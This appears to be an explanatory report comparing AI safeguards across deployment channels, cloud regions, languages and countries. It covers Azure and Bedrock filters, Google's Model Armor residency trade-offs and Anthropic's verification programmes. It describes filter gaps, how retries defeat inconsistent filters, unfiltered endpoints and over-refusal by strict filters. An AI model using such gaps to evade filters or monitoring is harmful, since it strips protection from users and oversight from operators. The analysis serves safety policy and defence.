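# How Safeguards on the Same AI Model Differ by Country, Cloud Region, Language and Deployment Channel

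## How one model can reach users with different safeguards

Companies that develop large AI models use safeguards to lower the chance of harm. Some are built into the model through training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. The rest are applied outside the model, as age limits, rules of use and filters that block answers. Two people using the same model may get different protection, because it depends partly on how a request reaches the model, what language it is in and where it comes from.

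Two users might ask the same model for the same harmful thing, one in English through the developer's app and the other in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, through a retailer's shopping assistant that runs on a cloud company's servers. The English request arrives with the developer's safety instructions and passes through the developer's filters. The Hausa request arrives with whatever instructions the retailer wrote. It may also pass through a filter that the cloud company built, but that filter may not work in Hausa. The model itself may refuse less reliably in Hausa than in English, and quite possibly nobody has tested whether it does.

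A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a model and offers it. A host, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, serves another company's model from its own servers. A deployer, such as a retailer, builds the model into its own product. The deployment channel is the route a user takes to the model. It can be the provider's app, the provider's API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model), a host, or a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

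### What "the same model" means

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Two users are using the same model if the same weights compute their answers. Everything else they interact with is part of a larger system.

Anthropic deliberately sells the same model weights with two sets of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the models' abilities, risks, tests and safeguards, describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for everyone, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current pair.

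With open-weight models, the name often stays the same while the service changes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that host such models, using data from the measurement service AI Ping. Of the 29 hosts in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, a popular Chinese model family. The paper defines what a customer gets by eight things: the model variant, the host, the protocol, the amount of text the service accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. This list does not include safeguards. The paper mentions that hosts add different "safety wrappers", but it measured price and performance. It therefore shows that one name can cover many services, but not how much those services differ in safety.

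Even the weights can vary a little under one model name. A host may store them at lower numerical precision to save memory, which is called quantization, and most hosts do not publish which precision they use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, published the precision of each model.

Abraham and Bucknall's paper also sorts the unannounced changes that companies make over time into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, through further training or quantization. System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, including the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model can use and the rules that route a request to one model or another. Surface-layer changes are differences between the chatbot and the API, or a switch to another model in the middle of a session. The categories also apply to differences between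 two users on the same day, and most of the differences between the English writer's safeguards and the Hausa writer's are in the system and surface layers.

One layer can affect another. When Anthropic's filters caught a risky request to Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The filters, which belong to the system layer, thereby caused a change in the surface layer, and the user got an answer from different weights.

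### The layers and who controls them

Six layers of protection matter for the comparison. "Region" here means a cloud region, a geographic group of data centres where a cloud company offers a given set of services.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it can vary with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusal | The provider, or anyone who retrains an open-weight copy | Language; channel only if someone has altered the weights |
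| System prompt | The provider in its own app, the deployer in other products | Channel; country, if the operator writes a local version |
| Input and output filters | Provider, host or deployer, sometimes more than one | Channel, region, language, country |
| Account monitoring | Whoever can see the traffic | Channel, region, language, country |
| Age and identity checks | Whoever manages the user's account | Channel, country |
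| Usage policy | The provider, with additions by hosts and deployers | Channel, country |

Refusal here means the model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so data centres in Frankfurt and Mumbai that use identical weights run a model with the same refusal training. That training may not work equally well in every language. The concern is greatest for low-resource languages such as Hausa, which have little digital text for training and testing.

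Two numbers describe how well refusal works. The first is the failure rate, the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The failure rate under jailbreaks is a poor guide to the rate for plain requests, so it matters which kind of prompt a test used. The second number is the rate of over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. Both numbers are needed because a model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless.

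Anthropic tests both on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Hausa is not among them. The company publishes a harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the failure rate. Deciding what counts as harmless takes judgement. In one test conversation, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders, who were strict by design, flagged many such answers, even when they discouraged drug use.

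A system prompt is text that a product's operator places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, so a deployer has to write its own.

A system prompt can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 on the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai, its consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. The same weights therefore gave harmful answers about eleven times as often on the API (5.33%) as in the app (0.47%). Over-refusal was 0% on the API and 0.34% in the app, which seems a small drawback.

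Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar gap in long conversations about child safety, where a simulated user tries to steer the model step by step. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of these conversations on the API and 99% on claude.ai. The prompt may not explain all of this gap, because the API results mix runs with and without extended reasoning before answering, while claude.ai always has that reasoning switched on. Fable 5.1 has it on in both places, so the prompt is more likely to explain the whole difference for that model.

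These figures come from tests without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs in production. The tests also leave out anything a deployer adds, and few deployers send users' messages to a model with no instructions at all. The API figure is therefore best read as a deployer's starting point. Anthropic urges developers to add safeguards comparable to its own system prompt wherever minors or bad actors may use the product. Developers can copy only part of that prompt, because Anthropic publishes just one version of the core prompt for its current models, the one for some chats with web search turned off.

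A filter, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. It can therefore block a harmless request that the model would have answered. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic described its filters as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

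Because a filter is separate from the model's weights, any company in the chain from developer to user can add one, and later companies cannot assume that an earlier one did. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. A filter may also cover fewer languages than the model, and it needs its own servers, which may not exist in every region.

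Account monitoring works on a longer timescale than a filter, which typically checks each request or answer as it passes. Monitoring can detect a pattern across many requests that are each innocent on their own, but this requires stored data. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services, so monitoring doesn't lapse merely because a customer came through a host. How much the provider can see still varies by channel. In its own app, a provider can usually tie a pattern to one person's account, while on the API the account belongs to the deployer and may have thousands of people behind it. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the provider sees none of the traffic.

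Age and identity checks determine who can use a model and sometimes which other safeguards apply. According to the Opus 5 card, the claude.ai app is for adults only, and Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards from business customers whose products serve minors. A fifteen-year-old may therefore be barred from the app but allowed to use the same model in a school product, whose supplier must provide those safeguards. Passing an identity check can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Mythos 5.2 as available only to organisations that have passed one of the company's verification programmes. Companies can also tie access to location through geoblocking, which switches a feature on or off according to the country a user appears to be in.

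The last layer is the usage policy, which lists what users may not do. As written, it is probably the most uniform layer. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply their policy to the service as a whole rather than to particular versions of a model. But a policy doesn't block anything by itself. If a user breaks a rule in Hausa and neither the filter nor the monitoring works in Hausa, the rule still applies but isn't enforced.

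### Same safeguards, unequal protection

A company can truthfully state that the same safeguards are installed everywhere while its users remain unequally protected. Installation can be checked against a list of components, but finding out how well the safeguards protect particular users requires measuring outcomes for those users.

Users can also be about equally safe with quite different safeguards, because a strong layer can make up for a weak or missing one. For example, a retailer's assistant that can only look up orders may need no filter for weapons questions.

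A hypothetical calculation makes both points concrete. Suppose the model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, and a filter catches a share *f* of those the model lets through. The share that ends in a harmful answer is then

(1 − *r*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose that for the English writer, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests (*r* = 0.95) and the filter catches 80% of the rest (*f* = 0.80). Of 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 950, the filter catches 40 of the remaining 50, and 10 get through, a failure rate of 1%. Suppose that for the Hausa writer, the model refuses 85% (*r* = 0.85) and there is no working filter (*f* = 0). Then 150 of 1,000 requests get through, or 15%.

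When the refusal rate drops from 95% to 85%, the share of harmful requests the model lets through triples. Losing the filter multiplies the overall failure rate by five. The first change alone would raise that rate from 1% to 3% and the second alone would raise it to 5%, but together they raise it to 15%. Systems with different safeguards can also have the same failure rate. For example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and has no filter fails 1% of the time, as the English writer's system does.

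This calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of the requests that get past the model as of harmful requests in general. In practice, *f* usually comes from tests on a general set of harmful requests, and those that get past the model may be harder for the filter to catch. In the English example, the filter might catch 80% of all 1,000 harmful requests and miss 200. If the 50 that get past the model are all among those 200, the filter stops none of them, and the failure rate is 5% instead of 1%. If none of them are, the filter stops all 50 and the failure rate is zero. The values of *r* and *f* alone do not determine where in that range a system falls.

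Language is an obvious reason to expect a failure rate at the bad end of the range, since a request in Hausa can be difficult for both the model and the filter. Averaging over languages hides this problem. Suppose half of all requests come from the English writer's system and half from the Hausa writer's. The average refusal rate is 90%, and the filter catches 40% when tested on all requests. With those averages, the formula gives a failure rate of 6%. The true average is 8%, midway between 1% for the English writer and 15% for the Hausa writer, and neither figure is the rate that either writer faces. The headline rates in Anthropic's system cards are also averages, over seven languages.

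## How protection changes with the deployment channel

Trained refusal is part of the weights, so a model normally has it in every channel. The other layers depend on who operates the route between the user and the model. The usual arrangement is:

| Layer | Provider's app | Provider's API | Cloud host | Hosted open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusal | As trained | As trained | As trained | As trained, unless someone has altered the weights |
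| System prompt | Provider's | Deployer's | Deployer's | Deployer's |
| Filters | Provider's | Provider's, plus any the deployer adds | Host's, plus the provider's for some models | Whatever the host or deployer adds |
| Account monitoring | Provider, user by user | Provider, but only at the level of the deployer's account | Host, and the provider if it gets the data | Host or deployer |
| Age and identity checks | Provider | Deployer; provider for special access | Deployer; provider for special access | Deployer or host |
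| Usage policy | Provider's | Provider's and deployer's | Provider's, host's and deployer's | Model licence and host's terms |

Most of the documented differences are in the filters. Microsoft filters unless a customer changes the settings, while Amazon leaves it to the customer to set up a filter.

### Microsoft's default filters

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud. By default, it applies filters to every model in the service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text models, the filters check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They rate the severity of what they find as safe, low, medium or high, and by default the service blocks content rated medium or high. Three further filters, which have no severity levels, check prompts for jailbreaks and answers for protected text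 and protected code. When a filter blocks something, the customer's software receives an error that names the category.

Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence covers references to terrorist groups, mass shootings and the Holocaust, even when the text doesn't endorse or glorify them. The default filter could therefore block legitimate work by a history teacher's AI assistant. For self-harm, the line between low and medium severity is hard to draw. Microsoft's example of low severity is a person who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice, but its definition of medium severity includes wishes and personal experiences of self-harm. One patient might therefore get an answer while another with much the same problem gets an error message.

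Image generators have extra filters on prompts, for example against depictions of public figures and deceptive pictures of political candidates. Microsoft's current page gives the default threshold of the four main filters for these models as medium, but its page for an older version of the Azure portal gives it as low, which would block more. A customer who relies on the default should probably test it. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that ought to trigger the filter and checking whether an error comes back.

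Customers can configure all of these policies, and for some deployments they can turn filtering off. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains this for "serverless" deployments, in which Azure runs a model from its catalogue and gives the customer an address to call. The customer can disable the filter when first deploying a language model, or later with a switch on the deployment's details page.

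Some traffic gets no filtering even if nobody touches that switch. Azure doesn't filter embedding models, which turn text into numbers for purposes such as search, or models that forecast time series. This seems reasonable, since neither kind writes answers for people to read. A more important exception is that the default filter on a serverless deployment works only when the customer's software calls the model through Microsoft's Model Inference API. If the software reaches the same deployment through a different API, there is no filtering unless the customer separately adds Azure's content-checking service. Microsoft warns that going without it raises the risk of exposing users to harmful content. For two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 models, which accept images as well as text, Azure's filters check only the text.

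Microsoft's filters are part of Azure, but OpenAI does some screening of its own on requests that don't go through Azure. In *Permission Denied*, a study of coding agents, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran into an OpenAI filter that blocks requests flagged as possible cybersecurity risks. A deployer who moves a product from Azure to OpenAI's API therefore loses Microsoft's filters and may become subject to OpenAI's. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor the coding study shows how much the failure rate would change, and the change might well be small for a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

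### Amazon's optional guardrails

Bedrock is the service for running models on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A Bedrock guardrail is a set of filtering rules that the customer configures and then names in each request. Whether the guardrail works depends on the region, the model and the endpoint (the address that receives the request).

According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, guardrails apply to models that customers call through the bedrock-runtime endpoint, but a second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, doesn't support them. Most models in the catalogue support guardrails. As of November 2026, the only text-writing models that didn't were GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. The other exceptions were models for embedding, ranking search results, speech and video.

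A request that names a guardrail and one of these models fails with an error message that the model doesn't support guardrails. The same request succeeds without the guardrail. Failing with an error is much better than silently ignoring the guardrail, because the developer learns of the problem. But the quickest way to get the product working again is to delete the guardrail, and a developer with a deadline may do that. An upgrade can cause the same problem, since TwelveLabs' Pegasus, a video model, supports guardrails in version 1.2 but not in version 1.5.

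Developers can still filter the unsupported models with a separate operation called ApplyGuardrail. It checks the content developers send it without calling a model, so it works alongside any model. The developer's software sends the user's message to ApplyGuardrail and passes it to the model only if it is acceptable. The software then checks the model's answer the same way before showing it to the user. This could protect users as well as a built-in guardrail would, but the developer's code has to make both checks and act on the results. If a colleague later adds a feature that calls the model directly, that feature will run without a filter and without showing an error.

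This also limits what a large organisation can achieve with a blanket rule. It might require all its teams to name an approved guardrail in every request, but teams using GPT 5.5 or the bedrock-mantle endpoint couldn't comply. They would have to build the separate check, and someone would have to verify that they had.

Azure turns on filters for four kinds of harm by default for OpenAI's text models, while Bedrock doesn't let developers attach its own filter to GPT 5.5 requests. Someone using similar products built on the two services would have no obvious way to tell that the filtering differs.

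### Looser safeguards for vetted customers

Some differences between customers are deliberate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, through two verification programmes. The safeguards for the two fields can be removed separately. When Anthropic launched the first pair of these models in June 2026, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

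Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the cybersecurity programme's three levels. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks, and allows up to 25 users. All three levels keep some prohibitions, including those on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and none changes the biology safeguards.

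The levels on offer depend on the channel:

- Anthropic's API and its Enterprise plan offer all three levels, while its Team and individual paid plans offer only Defense Access. The free plan offers none.
- Microsoft Foundry, which is Azure's service for AI models, and Google Cloud's Agent Platform also offer all three. On Google's service, the customer must first turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.
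- Other companies' products built on Claude, such as coding tools, can offer the first two levels.
- Amazon Bedrock offers the programme only to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its data retention rules.

These programmes loosen Anthropic's filters on the cloud hosts, so the filters evidently run there by default. AWS (2026) likewise describes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", meaning that extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a company offers it.

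Bedrock is restricted because the programme normally requires that a person can review the safety flags that automated systems raise, and Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Somewhat oddly, Bedrock customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain can get the looser filters, while those whose data is retained in the ordinary way cannot. Presumably Anthropic trusts the exempted organisations more. Anthropic is also working with AWS on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible customers keep the retained data in a cloud environment they control. Bedrock customers who join it will be able to apply to the programme.

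AWS sells Fable 5 both through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Claude Platform on AWS offers all three levels of the cybersecurity programme, with customers still paying through AWS. Two security teams that both buy from AWS can therefore have different safeguards because they chose different products.

These limits have also changed quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on the programme listed it as available on Anthropic's own products and Microsoft Foundry, but unavailable on Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

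Eligibility depends partly on country, though the published criteria address this indirectly. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that the capabilities will be diverted to other uses, and the risk that the organisation will be compelled to give access. A company in a country whose government can demand access to its systems would presumably find it harder to qualify, even if its work is purely defensive. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

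The early access programme for Mythos shows a similar pattern. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* relays a Financial Times report that the organisations came from countries with close relationships to the United States, including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. For a short time in June 2026, nationality also affected access to the public model, Fable 5. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company complied by shutting off both models for every customer. Anthropic later restored them.

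OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### How often filters intervene

Customers without special access may meet these filters quite often. Davidovich and colleagues measured this in August 2026, in a study mainly about how coding agents cope with the security restrictions that companies put on their computers. They ran twelve agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 801 trials per agent.

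One agent used Claude Fable 5, and the researchers kept Anthropic's default fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of all requests. It took part in 27.6% of trials, handling 12.9% from start to finish and sharing about 15% with Fable 5. Its share of requests is higher than its share of trials, so the trials it took part in had more requests than average.

Anthropic had reported a fallback in 20.9% of trials on the same benchmark, and in fewer than 5% of sessions among users in general. The benchmark includes tasks with a security theme, which probably explains most of the gap between the two figures. It's less clear why the outside researchers found a higher rate than Anthropic on the same tasks. The researchers' security restrictions probably don't explain it, because safety interventions were no more common under the stricter levels. These figures are all for the June model.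 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes changes in response to customers' complaints about the safeguards, so the current rate may be lower.

A fallback is designed to give the user an answer from a less capable model, so it isn't a safety failure. But a customer who pays for Fable 5 and does security-related work is often using a different model. How visible this is depends on the channel. Anthropic said at launch that it would tell users whenever a fallback happened. In the coding study, the researchers' software requested the fallback with each call. When Opus 4.8 answered, the agent received no sign of the switch, which appeared only in the records of the gateway that passed the requests along.

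OpenAI's cybersecurity filter worked differently in the same study. In 43 trials, it cut off the answer and directed the researchers to enrol in OpenAI's programme for verified security work, which they hadn't joined. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, automatically reconnected and tried again, and in 25 of those trials the answer resumed and the agent ran to the end. The filter also stopped some attempts at a task while letting identical ones proceed.

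Retries can greatly weaken an inconsistent filter. Suppose a filter blocks a particular request 80% of the time, at random, and the software tries five times. The filter blocks all five attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the request gets through 67% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. The tasks in this study were also legitimate, so letting them through did no harm. But protection depends on how often a request succeeds through the software people actually use, including retries.

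A provider's filters can also affect a model's safety score. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether office agents carry out actions that company rules forbid. When the provider blocked a request, Zhao and Lin normally counted the block as a safe stop if the rules forbade the action and as a failure if they allowed it. This is a sensible way to score a whole service, but it means the result may not hold for the same model on a host with different filters.

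### Open weights on other companies' servers

Protection on hosted open-weight models could vary even more, because the model's developer does not control the service. The most detailed comparison of such hosts, by Li and colleagues, barely covers safety, though some of its results suggest where safety differences could arise. The researchers used request logs, price lists, compatibility tests and speed measurements that the service AI Ping collected from October to December 2025. Several of them belong to the team that runs AI Ping, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest.

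Many of the measured differences between hosts concern only price or performance. Most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, while speed varied much more. Some hosts handled more than a million calls with under 0.3% of them slow, while nearly 5% of calls to others were slow. Using cheaper hosts would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing faster hosts raised average speed by about 90%.

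Three other differences could affect safety, although the study didn't test this:

- Hosts accept different amounts of text. If a host or an application shortens a long conversation to make it fit, it could cut out safety instructions from the beginning.
- Some hosts report errors badly. The study found failures that looked exactly like successful but empty answers, and error messages inside responses marked as successful. If a host reported a blocked answer in this way, a deployer's software might not recognise the block and might simply try again.
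- Hosts support different interfaces. Each model tested was available through an OpenAI-style interface from 12.2 hosts on average, and through an Anthropic-style one from only 3.6. On Azure and Bedrock the choice of interface can decide whether a filter runs, and the same could be true elsewhere.

Automatic routing could expose a single user to such differences from one request to the next. In the AI Ping data, 77.1% of default routing settings put performance first. If one host adds a filter and a faster one doesn't, a router that selects only for speed will send requests to the unfiltered host, even though no one decided to remove the filter. Customers can't easily check what they are getting, since hosts may also change prompts or substitute a related model. Even among the original providers, Abraham and Bucknall found none that lets outsiders verify which version it serves.

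The size of the resulting safety gap is unknown. It could be close to zero for a model that has been well trained to refuse harmful requests, and large for one that depends on outside filters.

### When different filters make sense

Identical filters for everyone would make some legitimate work impossible. A content moderator may need to ask a model whether a hateful post breaks the rules, but Azure's default settings check prompts and could block the post before it reaches the model. A psychiatric hospital needs an assistant that can respond when patients describe suicidal wishes. A security team has to confirm that a flaw in its own software is exploitable, and its request may look just like an attacker's. A strict filter causes harm when it stops these users from protecting other people.

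These cases support varying safeguards according to what the user needs. Anthropic tries to do this through its verification programme. It checks who applicants are, asks about their work and requires security measures in return for looser safeguards. It also tries to keep people it hasn't checked from getting those looser safeguards. A security firm needs separate approval before using its access for customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts to the model.

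The gaps on Azure and Bedrock are harder to defend on these grounds. Neither a hospital nor a homework app can attach a guardrail to GPT 5.5 on Bedrock, although the hospital may have good reason to want a looser filter and the homework app almost certainly doesn't. Such technical limits are common in new services and may disappear, but until they do, the protection available doesn't depend on who needs it.

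If no one switches a filter on, the practical responsibility falls on the deployer. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, and AWS leaves them to configure guardrails and check which models support them. This is reasonable insofar as the deployer knows who its users are. But a small deployer may not know that filters need switching on, and the host is in a better position to warn it because the host knows which endpoints and models lack them. The host also chooses the default. A filter is usually missing on Azure because someone changed a setting or used an unfiltered type of deployment, while on Bedrock it can be missing simply because nobody set one up.

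The provider remains responsible for the trained refusal, which may then be the only protection besides the deployer's instructions. Under Anthropic's programme, a company that wants to use its special access to serve customers must give the name and title of the officer who signs off on the service, which would help settle who is accountable.

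## How protection changes with the cloud region

Filters are separate from a model's weights, so a host has to either install each filter in a region or send the text to another region that already has it.

The deployer chooses the region, which may be far from the user. Someone in Nairobi might use an app that runs in Ireland and get whatever filtering the deployer has set up there. Regional gaps therefore matter most for deployers that can't choose their region freely, such as hospitals, banks and public bodies that must keep data in their own country.

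Nearly all the evidence comes from the hosts' own documentation. It shows which features each region offers, but not how many people use products that lack them.

### Why a filter may be missing

A region may lack a safeguard because it doesn't have enough spare computing power. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's content-checking service, lets customers build a filter for a new kind of harmful content from a few examples. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, this feature is available only in some regions because capacity is limited. The feature uses a GPT-like model to generate more training examples, so it probably needs more hardware than an ordinary filter.

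Companies also launch filters in stages. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* records that detectors for jailbreaks and for protected text, such as song lyrics, launched in selected regions in November 2023. Microsoft's tool for ranking users by signs of abuse also launched in a few regions, including East US, Switzerland North and France Central. Gaps like these often close as a launch proceeds.

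Data residency, the practice of keeping data within a particular territory, can cause more lasting gaps in protection. If a filter runs only abroad, then unless the host builds it inside the territory, the customer must either send users' text abroad or do without the filter.

### Amazon's two tiers

Cross-Region inference is Amazon's term for sending a request to data centres in another region for processing. Amazon extended it to guardrails in May 2025 as an optional way to cope with bursts of traffic, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025) describes. A month later, Amazon introduced a Standard tier with better filtering, which customers can use only if they opt in to cross-Region inference, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). The older filters remain available as the Classic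 tier, which doesn't use cross-Region inference.

AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier as more consistent than Classic against jailbreaks. Standard also looks for harmful content hidden in code, such as in comments or variable names, and covers many more languages than Classic, which supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS's comparison includes no failure rates, so it's hard to know how much protection a customer loses by staying on Classic.

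Suppose a hospital in Munich runs an assistant for patients on Bedrock in Frankfurt, with a Standard guardrail:

1. A patient's message arrives in Frankfurt, the source region.
2. The guardrail's settings include a profile, which determines where Amazon may check the text. From Frankfurt, the possible destinations are Frankfurt itself, Ireland, Paris, Stockholm, Milan and Spain.
3. Bedrock chooses a destination and sends the message there, encrypted, over Amazon's own network.
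4. If the message passes, the model writes an answer, and the guardrail checks that too, possibly in another region.

The guardrail's configuration stays in Frankfurt, but the patient's words may have gone to Sweden. If the hospital has to keep those words in Germany, it can't use Standard. It could use Classic, but Classic doesn't support German. Otherwise, it can run another filter on servers in Germany, which takes more work, or rely on the model's trained refusal.

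Customers elsewhere face quite different choices, as the routes in AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* show:

| Source region | Where Amazon may check the text | Does the text stay in one legal territory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four ordinary US regions | Three or four US regions | Yes |
| Central Canada | Two Canadian regions | Yes |
| London | London | Yes |
| Sydney, with the Australian profile | Sydney | Yes |
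| Six EU regions | Any of the six | Within the EU, but not within one member state |
| Tel Aviv | Tel Aviv and the six EU regions | No |
| United Arab Emirates | The UAE and nine Asia-Pacific regions | No |
| Other Asia-Pacific regions | Six to ten regions, depending on the source | No |

A London hospital can therefore have the Standard tier and keep all its text in London, which the Munich hospital can't do in Germany. The options can also differ within a country. A customer in Sydney can keep the checking in Sydney, while one in Melbourne has only the Asia-Pacific profile, which may send text to India, Japan, Singapore or South Korea.

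The routes from Tel Aviv and the UAE are surprising because AWS promises in its general description to keep requests within the geography where the data is originally stored. Evidently a "geography" is Amazon's own grouping of regions and may not match any legal territory. A customer with a residency obligation should check the list of destinations rather than rely on the general promise.

If the customer also uses cross-Region inference for the model itself, the model may run in another region. Any prompts and answers that Amazon keeps for abuse detection then stay in that destination region, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. A customer can't avoid this by blocking unwanted destinations, because blocking even one stops the routing from working properly.

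### What Amazon offers in each region

As of November 2026, AWS lists 25 regions where customers can use the safeguard tiers. One feature, the contextual grounding check, tests whether the source material given to the model supports its answer. The Standard version of this check is available in only 11 of the 25 regions: four in the United States, six in the EU, and Tokyo. Requests for it in any other region fail with a validation error.

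London is one of the 14 regions on the tier list that lack the Standard grounding check. Customers there can still use the Classic check, which is stricter and may block valid answers that summarise or reason about a source instead of restating it. The gap could well lead to over-refusal. For example, a London hospital's assistant might withhold a correct leaflet summary that the same assistant would give in Paris.

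No region in South America or Africa is on the tier list. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists São Paulo, which suggests that Bedrock customers there can use at least some models. It's less clear what filtering they can get. The tier list doesn't rule out an older kind of guardrail, and AWS's page on supported regions and models names the models that lack guardrails but no regions that lack them.

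Osaka and Hyderabad aren't on the list, yet Amazon sends text from other regions to both for checking, so a shortage of hardware can't fully explain which regions are listed. Perhaps Amazon hasn't finished launching the feature for customers in those two regions.

A developer in São Paulo could presumably call ApplyGuardrail, Amazon's standalone filtering operation, in a US region. That would make up for the missing tier, but the text would leave Brazil. This might be a small inconvenience for a company with no obligation to keep data in Brazil, but a Brazilian public hospital might not be able to do it.

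### Google's choice between filtering and residency

Google Cloud's filtering service, Model Armor, makes the conflict with data residency unusually plain. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* explains that some of its filters depend on services that might process data outside the customer's territory. When a customer sets up Model Armor with a template (a saved set of filter settings) and enforces residency, those filters become unavailable:

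| Region | Available filters when residency is enforced |
| --- | --- |
| EU and US regions | Harmful content, jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious links, child sexual abuse material and viruses |
| Tokyo, Mumbai, Singapore, London and Canada | Harmful content, jailbreaks and sensitive data, without multi-language detection |
| Seoul and Melbourne | Sensitive data only |

A deployer in Seoul who keeps the default settings can thus stop an assistant from revealing personal details, but gets no help from Model Armor against jailbreaks or hateful content. The same template in Frankfurt could cover both. Even Frankfurt wouldn't fully solve the Munich hospital's problem, because Google promises that data in use will stay within the EU, not within Germany.

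Customers in the restricted regions can get fuller filtering by turning off residency enforcement for data in use and in transit. Some have good reason to do so. A games company, for example, may care much more about catching abuse than about where a prompt briefly goes, but a hospital may not be free to make that choice. It's harder to accept that a customer in London must choose between keeping data in the UK and detecting child sexual abuse material, since it could reasonably want both.

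Google has changed its approach to this trade-off within a few months. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Data residency and endpoints* listed full filtering in Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, but no guarantee that processing would stay in the country. All four now have that guarantee by default but have lost some of the filters. India, Singapore and Canada already had this arrangement. A deployer in Seoul who relied on the June documentation could wrongly assume that a new template includes a jailbreak filter.

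Protection also depends on how a customer configures Model Armor. Google Cloud makes all the features available through floor settings, which set minimum rules for filtering, but whether processing stays in the territory depends on the location. An organisation in Seoul could therefore have jailbreak detection through a floor setting but not through a template.

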